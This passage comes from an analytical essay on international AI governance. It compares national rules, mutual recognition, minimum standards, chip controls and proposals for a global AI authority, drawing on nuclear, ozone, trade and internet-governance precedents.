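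Cooperation can expose countries to the same failure. Suppose all ten countries adopt the strict rule and use the same test, and a blind spot in that test adds a 1% yearly chance that a dangerous model gets through. The chance of a harmful release doubles from 1.0% to 2.0%, which cancels the advantage over the uniform compromise. Countries that share a minimum level of safety may therefore do better to keep several different tests.

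### Matching risks to options

A single model can pose several risks, and governments can handle each one differently. Canada could accept a Japanese certificate that a model reads X-rays accurately, apply its own discrimination law to hospitals that use it, and adopt an international minimum standard for biological weapons risks.

Bias is the easiest risk to leave to national governments. Voters disagree about which groups the law should protect, and Dennis, Clare and colleagues rated the benefits of governing bias internationally as lower or mixed. Mügge worries about foreign CV-sorting services, but a government can partly address this by regulating the employers that use them.

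Cyber misuse is harder to match to an arrangement. The ability to find software flaws helps the people who fix them as well as attackers, so a common rule against models with this ability could leave everyone's systems less secure. Shared warnings and better supervision of AI agents have fewer drawbacks. But one badly supervised agent can still do serious damage abroad, so protection depends on the weakest supervision as well as on everyone's combined efforts.

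For biological misuse and loss of control, the countries that matter most are those whose developers can build the most capable models. Few countries are in this group now, which makes an agreement easier, but more will join as the compute needed for a given capability falls. An agreement limited to the United States and China might cover most of the danger this year but much less in five years.

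These two rivals should also find a testing rule easier to accept than a limit on training, which Gan's model suggests would become harder to keep as their compute grew. GCSP considers testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release the strongest point of agreement between the two governments. It suggests a threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 training operations, combined with evidence that a model goes well beyond earlier ones. The table assumes that governments take these dangers seriously enough to give something up to reduce them. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely would need only the research in the last row.

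| Risk | Who suffers, and whose efforts matter | Options that fit | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer harm, such as software that misses tumours | Users in the country of sale; that country can protect them itself | Mutual recognition of tests; recognition of rules where the harm is minor | Developers avoid repeat tests, and the buying country keeps its own rule for dangers that buyers can't judge |
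| Bias, such as unfair hiring software | People in the country of use; that country can regulate employers and lenders | National rules, with shared testing methods | Countries protect different groups, and one country's lax rule does little harm elsewhere |
| Cyber misuse | People anywhere; mostly the sum of efforts, though one careless developer can do great damage | Coordinated warnings; common minimum rules on incident reports and supervising agents; a club that shares warnings early | Every flaw that someone fixes helps, and early warnings reward countries that contribute |
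| Biological misuse | Everyone; the laxest country with a capable developer | A common minimum test, with certified countries or a club to enforce it; a matching rule between the United States and China | Nobody can recall published weights, so recognition of lax rules would expose every country |
| Loss of control | Everyone; the most reckless leading developer, and the best research group | Matched limits between states with frontier developers; joint safety research | Each state fears losing ground if it acts alone, but one good method of control could serve them all |

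## The case for one binding authority, and the replies

Biological misuse and loss of control make the best case for a single global authority, because one careless country could expose all the others. The argument goes like this:

1. For some AI risks, one lax country is enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. Every option short of a single authority leaves some country lax.
3. A single authority would leave no country lax.
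4. So only a single authority will do.

Supporters can strengthen the case for a binding authority by pointing to what it could do that separate governments can't. A developer's own government is usually best placed to stop it, but that government also gains from the developer's taxes, exports and military value. An international authority would have less reason to overlook violations. It could order every developer to stop on the same day, so that no country lost ground by obeying. Its rules would also remain in force after a national election. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended American export controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026).

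### Which countries could cause a catastrophe

A lax country is dangerous only if someone there can build or obtain a dangerous model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* places frontier developers only in the United States and China. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada also train general-purpose models, but with less compute. Looser counts also show most models coming from the United States and China. In the sample used by *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models for 2025, American ones 68 and the rest of the world 17. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable American models, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean for the same year. The United States also has about three-quarters of the computing performance in the world's AI chip clusters, and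 China has about 15%, according to data in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

If only the most advanced models are dangerous, two governments could prevent most of the danger without an authority over the other 190 or so countries. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, more countries will be able to build a dangerous model every year. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that a determined state can always build last year's model. Suppose a model that costs $1 billion to train this year could help someone make a pathogen. If the compute needed for that capability falls tenfold each year, which is within the range of estimates that Barnett cites, an equivalent model will cost about $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. Dozens of governments and many companies could then afford one.

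Some people won't need to train a model, because anyone with enough chips to run a model with published weights can download it and try to remove its safeguards. For now, this puts most of the responsibility on the few countries whose developers publish powerful models. In July 2026, Chinese models with published weights accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many companies' models.

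Lax regulation in one country could be enough for a catastrophe, but today that is probably true of only two countries. The case for worldwide coverage will get stronger as older capabilities become cheaper.

### Whether chip controls could cover everyone else

Each of the other options leaves gaps when governments use it alone, but combinations do better. For example, the United States and China could set matching limits on their own developers, and the countries that make advanced chips could refuse to supply anyone who rejected those limits.

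In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, proposes something close to a single binding authority. Miotti believes nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than humans, and that even if one scientist found a way, a rival could rush ahead unless governments intervened. Each country in the treaty would enforce the ban at home, and members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried to build such a system. The ban is one of the strictest rules proposed, yet Miotti does not ask for a single authority to enforce it.

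Miotti thinks members could spot violations because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, used free satellite images to map the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But Miotti expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to make monitoring harder, perhaps impossible within a few years. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found similar doubts. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and nuclear control has no equivalent of a model that people can copy once its weights are public.

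Chip controls could probably keep most countries away from the frontier for several years. They could not bind China, which makes its own chips, or a country that had already bought enough. China would have to agree to limits, and a single authority would need the same agreement.

### Joining, obeying and staying

No country would have lax AI rules if every country joined and obeyed a single authority, but the same is true if every country kept a common minimum rule. The argument for a single authority compares an ideal version of it with the other options as governments actually practise them, so it matters how well a real authority would work.

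Governments came closest to such an authority for nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small.

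Chinese officials seem to have similar suspicions about AI. In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace and for tighter export controls to preserve the lead of democracies. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. It argues that a slowdown now would freeze the race while the United States is ahead, just as China's cheaper and faster-growing electricity supply begins to matter. The US government also objects, since President Trump rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. India did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal either, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*.

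A country that joins a global AI authority may still disobey it or leave. In 1993 the IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council for failing to comply with its inspections. North Korea left the agency the next year, withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI authority might have the legal power to shut down a training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia, but it would need someone to enforce the order, and the United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council.

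Getting every country to join might also require a weak rule. In the earlier example of ten countries, suppose the authority replaced every national rule with one that allowed a yearly failure rate of 0.5% in each country. The chance of a harmful release would be 4.9%, slightly higher than the 4.7% under separate national rules.

So it doesn't follow that only a single authority will do. A supporter can accept this and reply that if no available option is good enough, governments should work towards one that would be, even against long odds. History gives this reply some support. Historians of the Baruch Plan, whom Hatz cites, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when leaders seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. A serious AI disaster might create another such period, and a government with a finished design for a global authority would be better prepared for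 it.

### What the advocates ask for

The people who argue for a new international body mostly want something more modest than the authority in the argument.

Simon Chesterman, a lawyer in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). Both were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, Chesterman as its principal researcher. They see four problems with present arrangements. AI advances faster than governments can legislate. National rules diverge while companies and harms cross borders, and many countries will import rules they had no say in. Companies ask for trust but resist outside scrutiny. Without deliberate governance, AI will widen existing gaps in computing power, data, talent and bargaining power.

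Their agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, train regulators and give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. They would let a coalition of willing states start it, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis" and they don't want the United States and China to delay it. This would help countries that now have no say, but it would do little to stop a reckless developer in a country that stayed out. The agency is closer to the coordination and shared rules described in earlier sections than to a single authority.

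Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, asks for more in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Huang wants WAICO, the organisation that China proposed, to become a treaty body that can make and enforce binding decisions. Members would start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general aims, and add protocols with specific duties as they reached agreement. Huang borrows parts from several existing bodies:

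- inspections from the IAEA
- standing committees of specialists from aviation and telecommunications
- a council, adapted from the International Labour Organization, in which affected communities, developers and governments would have equal voices
- jointly funded research from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory

A fund and a shared pool of computing power would help poorer countries and give them a reason to join. Huang leaves military AI to separate treaties. That makes agreement easier, but the authority would not cover governments' secret military projects, which might be the most dangerous.

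The real WAICO does not yet resemble this. On 16 July 2026, eight days before Huang's post, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent body in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article does not mention binding standards or inspections.

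Judit Bayer, who teaches at a Budapest business university, takes the opposite approach to Huang in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* and keeps the mandate as small as possible. The organisation would cover only catastrophic risks, leaving out privacy, bias and market regulation, on which governments disagree. States, companies, researchers and civil society would share power. States could veto the basic standards but not decisions to enforce them, and a rapid-response unit could meet within hours.

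The organisation would enforce its principles through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software use a model running on its developer's servers. It would keep a register of approved APIs for high-risk models and remove any that broke them. Bayer also suggests a dedicated internet domain, ".aiapi", so that customers could recognise approved services. The organisation could act without waiting for a national court, much like the body that manages internet domain names, which works through contracts.

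Bayer acknowledges that developers could use unregistered connections or closed systems, but this gap is probably larger than the proposal allows for. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own chips needs no API, and several of this summer's break-ins began in a developer's internal testing. Bayer also says that the proposal does not call for "a single global regulator".

The organisation Huang proposes comes closest to a single binding authority, but Huang would build it by consent, one protocol at a time. So even these supporters of a new body would depend on intermediate steps for years.

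### When centralising helps

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to compare a single governing body with several. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and examine six considerations.

| Consideration | Effect of centralising | Historical example | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
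| Political power | Helps | Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules | A strong AI body could influence other bodies and act on forecasts of new risks |
| Efficiency and participation | Helps | Hundreds of environmental treaties each require meetings, reports and staff | Poor countries and campaign groups could follow one forum instead of dozens |
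| Slowness and brittleness | Harms | A 1947 trade round among 19 countries took 8 months; one that began in 1986 and grew to 125 took 91 | Rules could be out of date before they took effect |
| Breadth against depth | Harms | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote | The states that lead in AI are among the least willing to accept strict rules |
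| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO | Governments and companies can favour whichever forum asks least of them |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Many separate trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, after decades | AI bodies might organise themselves, but perhaps too slowly |

A single body could be brittle for several reasons. Lobbyists can concentrate on one target, although a company with a large staff can also outnumber everyone else across twenty forums. An institution built for one set of problems may not adapt when AI creates others. And if the one body fails, governments may lose confidence in the whole effort, whereas a group of separate bodies fails completely only if they all fail at once. Cihon and colleagues think good design can reduce these risks, for example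 with expiry dates, regular renegotiation and separate modules that members can add later. They also warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it would be hard to replace.

Forum shopping can speed up international agreement as well as slow it down. When talks on landmines stalled in the UN forum on conventional weapons, campaigners and sympathetic governments moved to a new forum and agreed on a ban, the Ottawa Treaty. Some major military powers, including the United States, China and Russia, never joined.

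Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United States blocked it in the G7, and the project moved to the OECD, where it became the Global Partnership on AI. The partnership now has 46 member countries, but Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026) points out that new members must endorse OECD principles they may have had no part in writing. WAICO, which Guey and colleagues describe as open to any state, can appeal to countries that resent this requirement.

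Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether AI institutions contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps, and reconsidering centralisation if they work badly together. Nearly seven years later the evidence is mixed. The network of AI institutes has agreed some testing methods, and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing fills a gap, at least on paper. But no body yet has the power to stop a dangerous training run abroad, and rival forums have multiplied. Speed and the trade-off between breadth and depth seem to matter most for catastrophic risks, and both count against starting with a universal authority. The savings from attending fewer meetings are real but much less important.

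### Who would lend the authority its power

Maas later developed these ideas in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), a book of more than 600 pages that offers governments tools for adapting overlapping institutions as AI changes, rather than a single blueprint. In an October 2026 review essay, Chesterman praises the book's range but objects that it separates the design of institutions from the question of who holds power. Maas uses "we" more than 400 times, often to say what "we" should do about AI. Chesterman replies that states, international bodies and companies have different powers and may have little reason to use them for a common purpose.

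Private companies decide what frontier models to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. UN members mostly make promises to one another. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, they committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law by 2030, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Chesterman does not think states have become powerless, and cites American chip controls as evidence of what some can still do.

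Anthropic disabled two models this summer after the US government barred foreigners from using them, which suggests that a company's home government can control it quite firmly when it wants to. If so, a global authority, whatever its voting rules, could control American developers only as far as Washington let it, and Chinese developers only as far as Beijing did. Cihon and colleagues make a similar point about the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO, which had American support and may have owed much of their strength to it.

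This creates a dilemma for supporters of a single authority. The authority can't impose a limit that the United States and China oppose. If both countries want the limit, they can enforce most of it through their own laws. An authority would still be useful then, because each side would want a neutral inspector and smaller countries would want a say, but it would add to an agreement that already existed.

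Chesterman also thinks that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. Three months earlier, he and Hall had urged governments not to wait for a crisis. These positions are compatible, since he can expect governments to wait and still want them to act sooner. But if he is right, whatever governments build before a crisis will probably be modest.

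### Whether weak agreements grow or get in the way

A modest agreement might prepare the ground for a stronger one, or it might let governments claim that they have already acted. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective body can block better efforts. Robert Trager, who proposed the country certification scheme described earlier, is more hopeful about starting small in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of an essay in the American magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Trager thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI is unlikely for now, but that a summit declaration could set up a standards body within months, much as the G7 created the FATF to fight money laundering. Governments could add stronger measures later. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

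The ozone treaties are the best evidence for this view. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required members to cooperate on research but not to cut their use of any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals responsible, by about the end of the century.

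The Montreal Protocol had two features that most AI agreements lack. Members had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and later to stop exporting to them, unless those countries could show that they were meeting the limits anyway. Members could also tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that bound those who had voted against. In 1990 they agreed to end the main uses by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member did. The threat of losing trade and the offer of money probably both helped.

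So a weak convention became a strict, nearly universal regime in about five years, while national governments remained responsible for enforcement. As with frontier AI, only a few companies made most of the product. But those companies had substitutes to sell, and no government thought CFCs would decide who dominated the next century. Air measurements could also expose cheating, which they can't do for a hidden training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted.

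Climate negotiators copied the sequence with less success. They agreed a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took until 2005 to enter into force and the United States never ratified it. The legal form was much the same in both cases, so the cost of the cuts and the number of countries that had to make them probably matter more than the form. Huang's plan for WAICO uses the same sequence.

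Separate treaties can also create problems for one another. For decades, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Its members agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs as well. A rule requiring frontier developers to publish their safety methods could have a similar side effect if those methods also helped others build more capable models.

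The history of trade agreements shows that a provisional agreement can last even when a more ambitious plan fails. After the Second World War, governments designed an International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries signed as a stopgap in 1947, lasted almost half a century. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When the WTO replaced it in 1995, rulings took effect unless every member agreed to reject them, and countries had to accept almost all the agreements as one package.

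This supports starting small, but 47 years is far too long for frontier AI. Each round of tariff cuts also gave exporters something to gain from the next one, while a safety rule mainly costs the companies that follow it. The World Trade Organization has also weakened. The United States has blocked the appointment of new appeals judges, so a country can now leave a ruling unresolved by appealing it. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) says that a single member can also stop a group of others from adding a new agreement, as happened with electronic commerce. It proposes putting AI rules into trade deals between pairs of countries instead.

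Internet governance has stayed fragmented. Different forums deal with technical standards, crime, human rights and war, and the UN's Internet Governance Forum has no mandate to set even common principles. About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened in 2001. Russia refused, partly because it objected to foreign investigators accessing data across borders, and campaigned for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024.

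The earlier treaty didn't stop its members from cooperating, but it didn't become universal, and its critics built another forum, much as China has with WAICO. Nobody can know whether Russia would have accepted a universal treaty in 2001, so the case doesn't prove that the smaller agreement hindered a universal one. It does suggest that rivals who don't help write the first rules may be harder to bring in later, which is a reason to involve China early, even in a modest AI agreement.
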